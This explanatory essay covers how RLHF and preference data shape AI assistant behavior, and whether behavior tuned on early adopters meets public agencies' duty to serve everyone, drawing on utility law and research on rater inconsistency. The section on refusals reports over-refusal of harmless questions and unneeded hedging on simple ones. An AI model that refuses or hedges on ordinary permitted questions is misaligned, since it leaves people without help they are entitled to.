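# Preference data from early adopters and the duty to serve an entire public

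## How feedback training sets an assistant's behavior

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write by predicting the next word or piece of a word. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it further to answer questions, keep a polite tone and decline some requests. Much of this training has relied on people who compare answers and pick the better one. Many of these people were paid workers or early customers of a commercial product, but governments and utilities now offer the same models to everyone they serve.

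Suppose a woman who has lost her job asks the assistant on a government benefits site whether she can still get help with her rent if her brother moves in. The assistant runs on a commercial developer's model. Its answer fills several screens of her phone. It gives the general rule under one heading and the exceptions under others, warns that circumstances vary, and suggests that she consult a qualified adviser. All of it may be correct, and a confident reader would find the relevant line in about a minute. But if she reads slowly, or English is her second language, she may give up and not claim. The answer's length and caution came with the model, and nobody at the agency chose them.

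In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), still the standard account of how new products and practices spread, the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how soon they adopt something. Innovators are the first 2.5 percent, and early adopters are the next 13.5 percent. With AI assistants, "early adopters" usually includes Rogers's innovators too, and means the people and firms that use a new product first and so supply most of the early feedback on it. A universal service obligation is a duty to offer a service to everyone in a territory on fair terms, including those who are costly to serve. The problem of transfer is whether behavior that a developer tuned on early adopters' feedback works as well for a whole population.

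### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of documents but has not been trained on instructions or preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped. The base model could already supply the name, but it had not been trained to respond to a prompt with just an answer.

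OpenAI established the usual way of teaching that habit when it built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

Comparisons came next, because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, raters (people a developer pays or recruits to judge a model's answers) ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so the work produced far more comparisons than prompts. These records of which answer a person judged better are called preference data.

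Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second model on the comparisons. Given a prompt and an answer, this reward model predicts how much raters would like the answer, expressed as a single number. In the final stage, optimization, the assistant answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to the version trained on the example answers, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those raters saw.

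During optimization, a reward model scores individual answers in place of the raters, so the preferences they showed on tens of thousands of prompts spread to questions that none of them ever read. Ouyang and colleagues saw some of this spread in InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training. This is mildly encouraging evidence that the general habit of doing what a user asks can transfer, but it leaves open whether the way the model answers suits the new user.

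### How a choice becomes a score

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the rater's choice to the reward model's number. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is one half. If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. Training makes thousands of small adjustments to reduce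 these penalties, which brings the rewards into line with the raters' choices.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent. A reward therefore has no absolute meaning, and an answer can win a comparison without being good. Lambert makes the same point about preference data in general. If both answers shown to a rater would be too long for the benefits claimant, the rater still picks one, and the reward model is trained to score it higher.

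*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method of the same name, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method expresses an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the tuned model makes that answer than the starting model did, then puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula to train the assistant.

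With either method, a disagreement among raters is reduced to a single number. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a detailed answer and 30 prefer a short one, the best-fitting difference in reward is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. A standard reward model does not record who the 30 were or what they had in common. Optimization can then enlarge the majority's lead. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result of this stage multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty on drift from the starting model. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model matches the 70–30 split when β is 1, but favors the detailed answer by (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to one, when β is 0.1. Actual training does not reach this ideal exactly, and real prompts have many more than two possible answers. Still,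 a preference that most raters held, and a sizable minority did not, can become nearly the only behavior that any user meets. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. The raters whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

### What feedback changes, and what it mostly leaves alone

Lambert's comparison of two Tülu 3 models shows how preference training affects length and layout. Both models came from the same base model, but only one had gone through preference training. Asked to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model without it wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The other wrote a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though its developers had used a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for length. Both answers contained much the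 same information. Lambert notes that greater length has repeatedly correlated with raters' preferences.

An assistant's caution may also come from the instructions given to raters. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several possible answers when one was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. Raters may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. If this explanation is right, the hedging came from the instruction at least as much as from the raters' own tastes.

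Refusals come partly from the same kind of training, which developers adopted early on to make models both helpful and harmless. It can also make a model refuse harmless questions, and developers now test for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports very low rates of such over-refusal. A model's tone can vary without changing its decision to refuse. In an example Lambert gives, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model into several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version refused, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches.

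Feedback training also shapes the reading level of an assistant's answers. A rater chooses a whole answer, including its vocabulary and sentence length, and the reward model learns from whatever distinguishes the preferred answer. Raters who read easily have little reason to mark an answer down for a hard word, so unless their instructions mention plain language, their choices will probably do little to encourage it.

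Preference training hardly changes what a model knows about the facts the claimant needs, such as the income limit or the deadline for an appeal. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the documents used to train the base model, and an agency can supply current rules alongside the question. As a rough indication of the proportions, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), while the InstructGPT training on top of it took 60, less than 2 percent as much. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting the desired behavior from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. In their example, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

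This kind of selection does affect accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. That difference would matter a good deal to a benefits agency that feeds its own rules to a model, even though the training added no new facts about benefits. Lambert also warns against treating everything after the base model as a matter of style. Developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which improves a model's ability to reason. The reward there comes from checking the answer rather than from people's preferences.

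### Where behavioral targets come from now

A behavioral target is the conduct that a developer trains a model towards, such as the length, tone, caution and reading level of its answers. In InstructGPT's time, the example answers, the raters' choices and the instructions they worked from mostly defined the target. The large laboratories now also write it down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target that the company trains towards and tests against. Some of its rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that a developer or user can change by asking, such as the tone, depth and format of answers. OpenAI revises the text in response to public comments and experience with the product, and usually aims no more than three months ahead of what the models do. The company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully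 match the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states the aim of creating models that meet "the needs of users and developers", as part of a mission to benefit all of humanity. Under this wording, the benefits claimant is a user and the agency that builds a service on the model is a developer. The wording less clearly covers someone who tried the assistant once and gave up, though an agency with a duty to serve everyone must still serve that person.

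Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Lambert explains how the company's original method, Constitutional AI, turned written principles into training data. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against one of the principles and revises it, and the revised answers then serve as examples to imitate. A model also picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace the raters' choices, and the later stages of training run as before.

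Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human judgments are noisy but have little bias, whereas an AI judge is consistent and repeats whatever bias it has throughout the data. The AI judge is usually an assistant that earlier feedback shaped, so replacing raters with it may preserve earlier raters' tastes, unless it is given written principles for judging by something else, such as whether a person with little schooling could follow the answer.

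Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that it still pays workers through data platforms to choose between answers and to do safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert notes that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI feedback behind the newest models is not public. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" in the data, but a project manager or client often decides which values the annotators should put first.

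Users of the live product also supply feedback. Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. Some companies train later models on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. The feedback comes from users who choose to give it, and in a product's first years those users are early adopters.

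## What a duty to serve everyone requires

Unlike an electricity company or a benefits agency, a company that sells an AI assistant can choose which customers to pursue, and it can sensibly start with people who already like new technology. English law required innkeepers to serve the public by the early 1600s, and courts and legislators have since placed similar duties on gas, electricity and telephone companies.

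### A duty older than utilities

In the United States, a public utility must connect customers in its territory who ask for service and keep serving them, whereas an ordinary business may refuse a customer or set its own terms. Rossi (1998), in *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, describes this duty as largely a condition of the utility's monopoly franchise. It can apply even when a customer will cost more to serve than the company can expect to earn. The duty has limits. Rossi's article opens with a power company in Orlando that had cut off a family's electricity because the parents had not paid for three months. Their ten-month-old baby needed machines to survive.

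*The Innkeeper's Tale* (Bogen, 1996) traces the innkeeper's duty to accept every traveler to fear of crime. In 1345 William Beaubek sued a London innkeeper over a strongbox stolen from a rented room, and argued that every innkeeper must answer for guests' goods. Courts later made this a general rule. Roman law had a similar rule, but Roman innkeepers could escape liability by turning away any guest who would not waive it, which an innkeeper who had to accept every traveler could not do. Bogen rejects the usual explanation for the duty, which is monopoly: a traveler who finds only one inn on the road is at the innkeeper's mercy. English judges of the early seventeenth century were in fact debating whether there were too many inns.

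This history matters because a duty that rested only on monopoly would lapse once competitors arrived. Cherry (2015) found that supporters of deregulation in the United States and Canada had made this argument about telephone companies, and considers it a misreading of the common law. Current practice in Great Britain supports Cherry's view, since households can choose among competing energy suppliers and every supplier still has duties to its vulnerable customers.

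### Why a firm free to choose behaves differently

By 1895 the Bell company had held a monopoly on American telephones for 18 years, and about 90 percent of telephone users were businesses. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population but 3 percent of the subscribers, according to *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994).

Cost is part of the usual explanation. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that telephone companies earn more in cities, where they can spread fixed costs over many more users. For example, a line that costs $100,000 to build works out to $100 per customer if it serves 1,000 customers in a city, but $5,000 per customer if it serves 20 on a country road. Businesses will also pay more than households or schools for the same service.

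Mueller doubts that cost explains why Bell left out farms and small towns. When human operators still connected calls, big city exchanges were expensive to run, while the small switchboards that country towns needed were cheap. In Mueller's account, Bell left these places out as a matter of policy, following the model of the telegraph, which linked businesses in the main commercial centers.

Farms got telephones after Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent companies moved into the places Bell had skipped, and the two sides refused to connect their networks. Subscribers to one network could not call subscribers to the other, so each side had a strong reason to sign up as many people as possible. By 1920 about 39 percent of American farms had a telephone, compared with 30 percent of all households.

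Competition can bring service to people whom a monopolist ignored. It did so with telephones because every new subscriber was someone the existing subscribers could call. But one person's use of an AI assistant does much less for other users, so a developer has less to gain from reaching the last tenth of a population. If one improvement would help 60 percent of users and another, at the same cost, would help 2 percent, a commercial developer will normally make the first. An agency with a duty to the 2 percent may have to pay for the second.

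Sources disagree about when serving everyone became American telephone policy. The Supreme Court dates it to the Communications Act of 1934, which directed the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States". Mueller points out that the Act never uses the term "universal service", and that its sponsor in the House said it left existing law unchanged. By Mueller's account, regulators began deliberately subsidizing household rates only around 1970, when at least 85 percent of households already had a telephone.

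The subsidies worked by charging some customers more so that others could pay less. In an example the Court repeats, a large New York brokerage firm that made many long-distance calls helped pay for the local service of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town to the north. Such hidden subsidies are hard to keep under competition, because a rival can offer the brokerage firm a lower price. When Congress opened the industry to competition in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it replaced the hidden subsidies with an open fund under section 254.

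Each quarter the FCC divides the expected cost of its universal service programs by the telephone companies' total expected revenue, and every company pays that share of its own expected revenue. The share was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022, and companies could pass the charge on to their customers. The money supports rural service, schools, libraries, rural health care and a discount, usually $9.25 a month, for low-income households. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power by letting the FCC set the size of the charge. The Supreme Court upheld the fund by six votes to three in June 2025.

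Section 254 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code defines what serving everyone means in telecommunications. The definition is useful here, although the law does not govern an AI assistant on a utility's website. It says rural and low-income consumers should have services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, at comparable rates. The supported services are an "evolving level" that the FCC revises as technology changes. As the Court reads the statute, a service qualifies for support only if it is essential to education, health or safety and a substantial majority of households already subscribe to it. Congress thus left new products to the market until most people had them, whereas an agency that makes the public go through an AI assistant to get benefits does not wait for most people to adopt the technology.

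### The rules that apply to an assistant

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. It applies to a state benefits agency or a utility only if that organization takes federal funds. Executive Order 13166, which President Clinton signed in August 2000, directed federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organizations they fund. President Trump revoked it on March 1, 2025, in Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language. The Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* puts the number of people with limited English at nearly 28 million.

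The new order allows agency heads to keep producing documents and services in other languages, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. But the Justice Department withdrew its old language-access guidance in April 2025 and issued a replacement in July. The National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025) reports that, under the new guidance, anyone who challenges an English-only rule needs evidence of intent to discriminate. The trade publication Slator reports that the department also urged cuts to "non-essential" language services and backed AI translation, which could leave more people with limited English depending on a model's output.

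In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) went further and removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. Disparate impact means a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The department reasoned that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination. The law firm Akerman links the change to *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court case that arose from Alabama's English-only driving test. Other agencies have their own Title VI regulations, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has since made the same change.

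If an AI assistant answers worse in Spanish because most of its raters worked in English, it harms Spanish speakers, though probably nobody intended it. Disparate-impact rules could cover such a case, but the Justice Department now interprets Title VI as not covering it.

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly and for the intended audience in documents that people need to obtain a benefit or service. It lists letters, forms, notices and instructions, on paper or on screen, but Congress passed it long before agencies had assistants that compose a new answer for each person. Courts cannot review whether an agency has complied with the Act, so a claimant who cannot understand an answer cannot use the Act to challenge it in court.

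Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has more force. Federal agencies must make their technology accessible to people with disabilities unless this would be an undue burden, and people can file complaints or sue. A chat window must therefore work with a screen reader and without a mouse. The technical standard behind Section 508 includes a reading-level test only in its strictest tier, which agencies do not have to meet, so an assistant can pass every required check and still write answers that many users cannot follow.

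In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires listed public authorities, and other bodies when they carry out public functions, to consider how their services affect people with different protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race. The UK government's non-statutory *Public Sector Equality Duty* guidance explains that they must also monitor the actual impact. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, has published a guide to applying the duty to AI. But an authority that has properly weighed the effects may still lawfully run a service with unequal results. Low literacy is also not a protected characteristic.

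A private energy supplier in Great Britain has more specific duties under its license from Ofgem, the energy regulator. It must offer a range of contact methods that meet its customers' needs, give priority to vulnerable people who need immediate help, and make its enquiry service free to those who are struggling to pay. In *Consumer Standards* (2025), Ofgem added a requirement for round-the-clock help for households that lose power or gas through a meter fault. These conditions are binding. Ofgem's *Guidance on expectations for consumers to be able to contact their supplier* (2025) creates no new obligations, but suppliers must have regard to it. In that guidance, Ofgem expects suppliers to provide, for example, a telephone line for people who cannot use digital services.

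European Union law uses the term "services of general economic interest" for activities that benefit the public and that the market would not supply on acceptable terms, or at all. According to the law firm CMS, a utility becomes obliged to provide such a service when a public authority entrusts it with one. *Protocol (No 26) on Services of General Interest* lists affordability, equal treatment and universal access among the Union's shared values, but leaves authorities wide discretion over how to provide the services. The newest measure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2630* (2025), covers when governments may compensate providers without breaking the rules on state aid. A particular utility's duties to its customers depend on the terms of its entrustment and the law of its country.

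| Rule | Status | Public body | Private utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI (US) | Binding; Justice Department rules now cover only intentional discrimination | If it receives federal money | If it receives federal money |
| Executive Order 13166 (US) | Revoked March 2025 | No longer | No longer |
| Plain Writing Act (US) | Binding, but courts cannot enforce it | Federal agencies only | No |
| Section 508 (US) | Binding | Federal agencies only | No |
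| Public sector equality duty (Great Britain) | Binding | Yes | Only for public functions |
| Energy license conditions (Great Britain) | Binding | No, unless it holds a license | Licensed suppliers |
| Ofgem's contact guidance (Great Britain) | Guidance | No, unless it holds a license | Licensed suppliers must have regard to it |
| Services of general economic interest (EU) | Binding once entrusted | If entrusted | If entrusted |

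### Turning the duty into measurements

An engineer could not test an assistant against most of these rules as written, but the rules suggest four things an agency can measure: whether people can use the service at all, whether they understand the answer, whether they end up with the right result, and whether they can reach a person.

Access is the share of a group who can open the service and ask it a question, including people who have no smartphone or little English. An agency can measure comprehension by asking users to explain in their own words what they have to do next. A readability formula is cheaper, but it measures the text rather than the reader's understanding. For the benefits claimant whose brother is moving in, the correct outcome is getting the rent support she qualifies for, and an accurate answer does not achieve that if she stops reading halfway.

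Losses at each stage compound. Suppose 95 percent of a group can use an assistant, 85 percent of those get a correct answer, and 80 percent of those understand it. Then 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 65 percent of the group, get a correct answer and understand it. The agency could still truthfully report that its assistant is 85 percent accurate.

Access to a person also needs to be measured carefully. Ofgem may ask a supplier to explain average call waiting times much longer than five minutes. The average is a median, so almost half of callers could wait far longer without affecting it. Timing also starts only when a caller chooses to speak to an agent, which leaves out time spent in the automated menu. If a supplier put an AI assistant in front of its staff and timed calls the same way, the minutes a customer spent trying to get past the assistant would not count. In an earlier analysis of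 opening hours, Ofgem left out contact methods that it judged had no human staff behind them, such as a completely virtual assistant. That was a choice for one analysis, not a rule, but it is a sensible precedent because customers may have access to a chatbot all night and still be unable to get help from a person.

### Why an average cannot prove compliance

Suppose an agency finds that its assistant answers 90 percent of questions correctly. That figure is consistent with 92.2 percent accuracy for nine tenths of users and 70 percent for the remaining tenth:

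0.9 × 92.2 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.98

The smaller group gets a wrong answer 30 percent of the time, nearly four times as often as everyone else. If a million users ask one question each, 30,000 people in the smaller group get a wrong answer. An assistant that was always right for nine tenths of users and always wrong for the rest would also score 90 percent overall.

A rising average also doesn't show that the smaller group is doing better. If accuracy for the larger group rose from 92.2 to 95 percent and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would reach 92.5 percent. To get the same overall increase from the smaller group alone, the agency would have to raise that group's accuracy by about 25 points. A team trying to improve the average will therefore usually work on the majority's questions.

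Ofgem acknowledges that average waiting times do not reflect the service that the "worst served customers" receive. An assistant's average performance can also hide poor service to some users, so an agency has to measure the worst-served group separately. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain only about 100 people from the smaller group, which gives its 70 percent figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. To bring the margin down to three points, the agency would have to deliberately recruit about 900 people from that group.

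People in vulnerable situations can be hard to find. Ofgem notes that many of them do not describe themselves as vulnerable, and that circumstances change. Usage records also leave out anyone who never asked a question.

### Equal treatment, a minimum standard or equal outcomes

Whether the assistant in this example meets a duty to serve everyone depends on what the duty means. If it means equal treatment, the agency must offer everyone the same service on the same terms. This standard is easy to check without personal information about users, and it is close to the Justice Department's present view of Title VI. The assistant meets it because everyone gets the same model. But the benefits claimant gets the same several screens of text as a lawyer would, which may amount to no service for her.

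A minimum standard requires that every group get at least a certain level of service. The assistant would pass if the floor were 65 percent accuracy and fail if it were 80 percent, so the result depends on who sets the floor. Telecommunications law offers a model. In a 2026 review, the European Commission described universal service obligations as a safety net that ensures affordable and adequate internet and voice service. Under a fixed floor, the gap between the floor and the service other groups get can still widen. The "reasonably comparable" test in Section 254 guards against this by raising the standard for rural service as city service improves.

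Equal outcomes would require the agency to close the accuracy gap between 92.2 and 70 percent. This reading gives the most weight to the smaller group's losses, but an agency does not control everything that affects an outcome, such as how much schooling a person had. The agency could also comply by lowering accuracy to 70 percent for everyone. None of the rules described here requires equal outcomes, though the public sector equality duty comes closest by requiring authorities to look at the differences.

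A minimum standard with a comparability test is the most defensible of these readings. Telephone regulators have long used this approach, and an agency can measure whether it meets the standard. An agency could still pass the comparability test by making the majority's service worse, but the fixed minimum limits how much worse. This reading may also oblige an agency to treat people differently, for example by giving one user a shorter answer and another a telephone call.

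## Four views on whether commercially tuned behavior suits a public service

An agency that accepts a duty to serve every group adequately may still be unsure what to do with a model that a developer tuned on other people's feedback. Some people would use the model largely as it is. Others would retrain it on the public's own judgments, and a third group would retrain it on a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences. A fourth group thinks that meeting the duty depends mainly on keeping staff whom people can reach.

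### The behavior transfers well enough

The case for using the commercial model starts with how often people agree on which answer is better. If one answer gives a benefits claimant the current income limit and another gives last year's, a lawyer and a person who left school at 14 will both want the first. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sharply criticizes the preference data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

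Scale also helps, because more than a billion people now use AI. Early adopters are therefore a shrinking share of users, and a company that sells to all of them has commercial reasons to fix answers that confuse people. A model that makes fewer mistakes about rules should also make fewer for the people it serves worst.

On this view, an agency can handle the remaining problems through the service layer, meaning everything a deployer builds around a model without retraining it: instructions, document search, filters and handover to staff. For example, the agency can tell the model to answer in three short sentences and rely only on official pages. The British government has taken this approach with GOV.UK Chat, which uses a commercial model to answer questions based on official guidance.

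The best objection is that people may agree on little beyond the words they use. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should act like a human.

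This objection is weaker for a benefits agency than for a general chatbot. Official rules settle what is true about rent support, so the agency does not have to reconcile competing ideas of truth. The 49 percent is also a poor measure of disagreement, because the answers averaged only 40 words and leaving truthfulness out is not the same as rejecting it.

The billion users are the weaker part of the case for transfer, because their number provides no information about people who tried an assistant once and gave up. An instruction to write simply helps the claimant only if the model can follow it without leaving out the exception that covers her brother.

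### The public should supply the feedback

If the raters were too narrow a group, the obvious remedy is to collect judgments from a broader one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) defends this remedy, partly on the ethical ground that a model trained on a narrow group's judgments carries that group's values to everyone else.

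The other part of the argument is that no single group sees everything. A company learns more about its weaknesses by asking staff at every level than by asking only its top managers. What people notice also depends on their position in society. Primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what males did, and recognized the active role of females only after more women entered the field. Similarly, a rater who has lived on benefits may notice that an answer omits what happens to the rent while a claim is pending.

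Barman, Lohse and de Regt think feedback from live users does not solve the problem. By January 2024 people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers, but those users were probably younger and better educated than the public. Charging for the stronger model narrowed the group further.

They propose that developers decide openly whose perspectives the raters should represent, and that a varied panel write the raters' instructions and monitor the work. Raters who disagree would discuss and revise their judgments, and reward models would preserve any remaining disagreement. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues put part of this proposal into practice with PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries.

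Barman, Lohse and de Regt acknowledge the difficulty of deciding whom the raters should represent. Gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality are natural criteria, but there may be many more. A panel that mirrors the public will also include some sexists and racists. The three philosophers would keep those raters' sexist and racist values out of the instructions, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible boundary.

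*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers the most useful reply, distinguishing three roles that raters might have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the population. The panel needs to be representative only if raters have this authority or are providing evidence of a community's opinion.

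Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters to suit each one. A benefits agency could ask its caseworkers whether an answer states the rule correctly. To learn whether people with little schooling can follow the answer, the agency needs many such readers, whatever their share of the population. Whether the assistant should volunteer advice on appealing the agency's decisions is a policy question, on which a representative panel has a legitimate claim to be consulted.

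Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) raise a more technical objection in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They argue that no computationally practical training method can closely represent a huge, varied population and also withstand manipulation and changing conditions. Developers choose similar raters because agreement makes the data cleaner, while adding other groups makes it noisier and easier to sabotage. The computation needed to protect every group against every disturbance grows as 2^d, where d is the number of features that describe the context. That factor is about a thousand for 10 features and about a million billion for 50.

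This result concerns an extreme target, which is to represent a global population with an error below 0.01 and a failure rate below 0.001. An agency that serves one territory can accept a less strict target, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of values or threats. They also define representativeness by the population's average judgment of the model, which can hide poor service to a minority.

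A more practical worry is that small groups will be outvoted, since a standard reward model favors the majority's choices. If 10 members of a representative panel of 100 have trouble reading, the panel's feedback may do little to help people like them unless the training gives their judgments extra weight.

### Preferences are the wrong target

Some people think a public service should train and test its assistant against entitlements and outcomes, because a claimant's entitlement to rent support depends on the rules, not on how she would rate the assistant's answer.

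*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds against the assumption, made in most work on alignment, that an AI system should satisfy a person's preferences or, where it serves many people, their combined preferences. Preferences come from values and reasons, and circumstances can distort them. People adapt what they want to what is available, a point the paper takes from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A customer used to waiting 40 minutes on hold might give top marks to an assistant that answers immediately but incorrectly. A majority can also overlook harm to others. If most raters do not recognize an antisemitic trope, training on their judgments will not teach a model to avoid it.

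They would instead align each system with standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. Ratings would then only show whether the system meets those standards, and designers could combine them in whatever way best suited that purpose. To judge harm, designers might choose the raters most exposed to it, or give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. A similar rule for judging clarity would stop fluent readers from outvoting people who read poorly.

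A public agency is better placed to do this than the maker of a general chatbot, because legislatures and regulators have already negotiated many of the standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and instead relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether ratings record preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway. In other cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

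The team looked for both in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person rated very similar material at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. Just over half of the 136 PRISM pairs involved different answers to the same or a similar prompt, which a rater might reasonably score differently. So the team looked closely at 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model more than once.

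One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences built on the spot. One of the 14 was a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive. Of the other five cases, four looked like confusion about the task and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

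The geocaching case is the most relevant to a public service, since people ask agencies many factual questions. Still, the team selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally.

Wording also affected the scores. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and about one in six of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

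The team then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels a model would learn from. For each rater and topic, they divided the variance of the rater's harm scores on that topic by the variance expected in random samples of that person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. When the team filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

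The 18.6 percent figure, nearly one label in five, needs to be read with caution. The simulation behind it used a drastic filter, splitting the raters at the median and discarding half of them. Five raters at a time then voted on each prompt. According to the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, but the appendix does not show how these counts produce 18.6 percent.

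Another weakness is that the consistency measure treats varied scores within a topic as instability, even though prompts on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are. The team itself considers a request for a graphic story about children abusing a cat worse than a request for a milder one. A rater who agrees and scores the two far apart will look less consistent, so the filter may remove some of the most attentive raters. The experiment is good evidence that harm labels depend heavily on who does the rating, but much weaker evidence that the consistent raters were right. The team leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

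Collecting feedback from a more representative panel of the public would probably produce just as many unstable ratings. Among 97 PluriHarms raters, age, education, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. For the same reason, an agency that screened raters for consistency would not obviously exclude poorer or less educated people. To check consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of the items twice. At 5 percent, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

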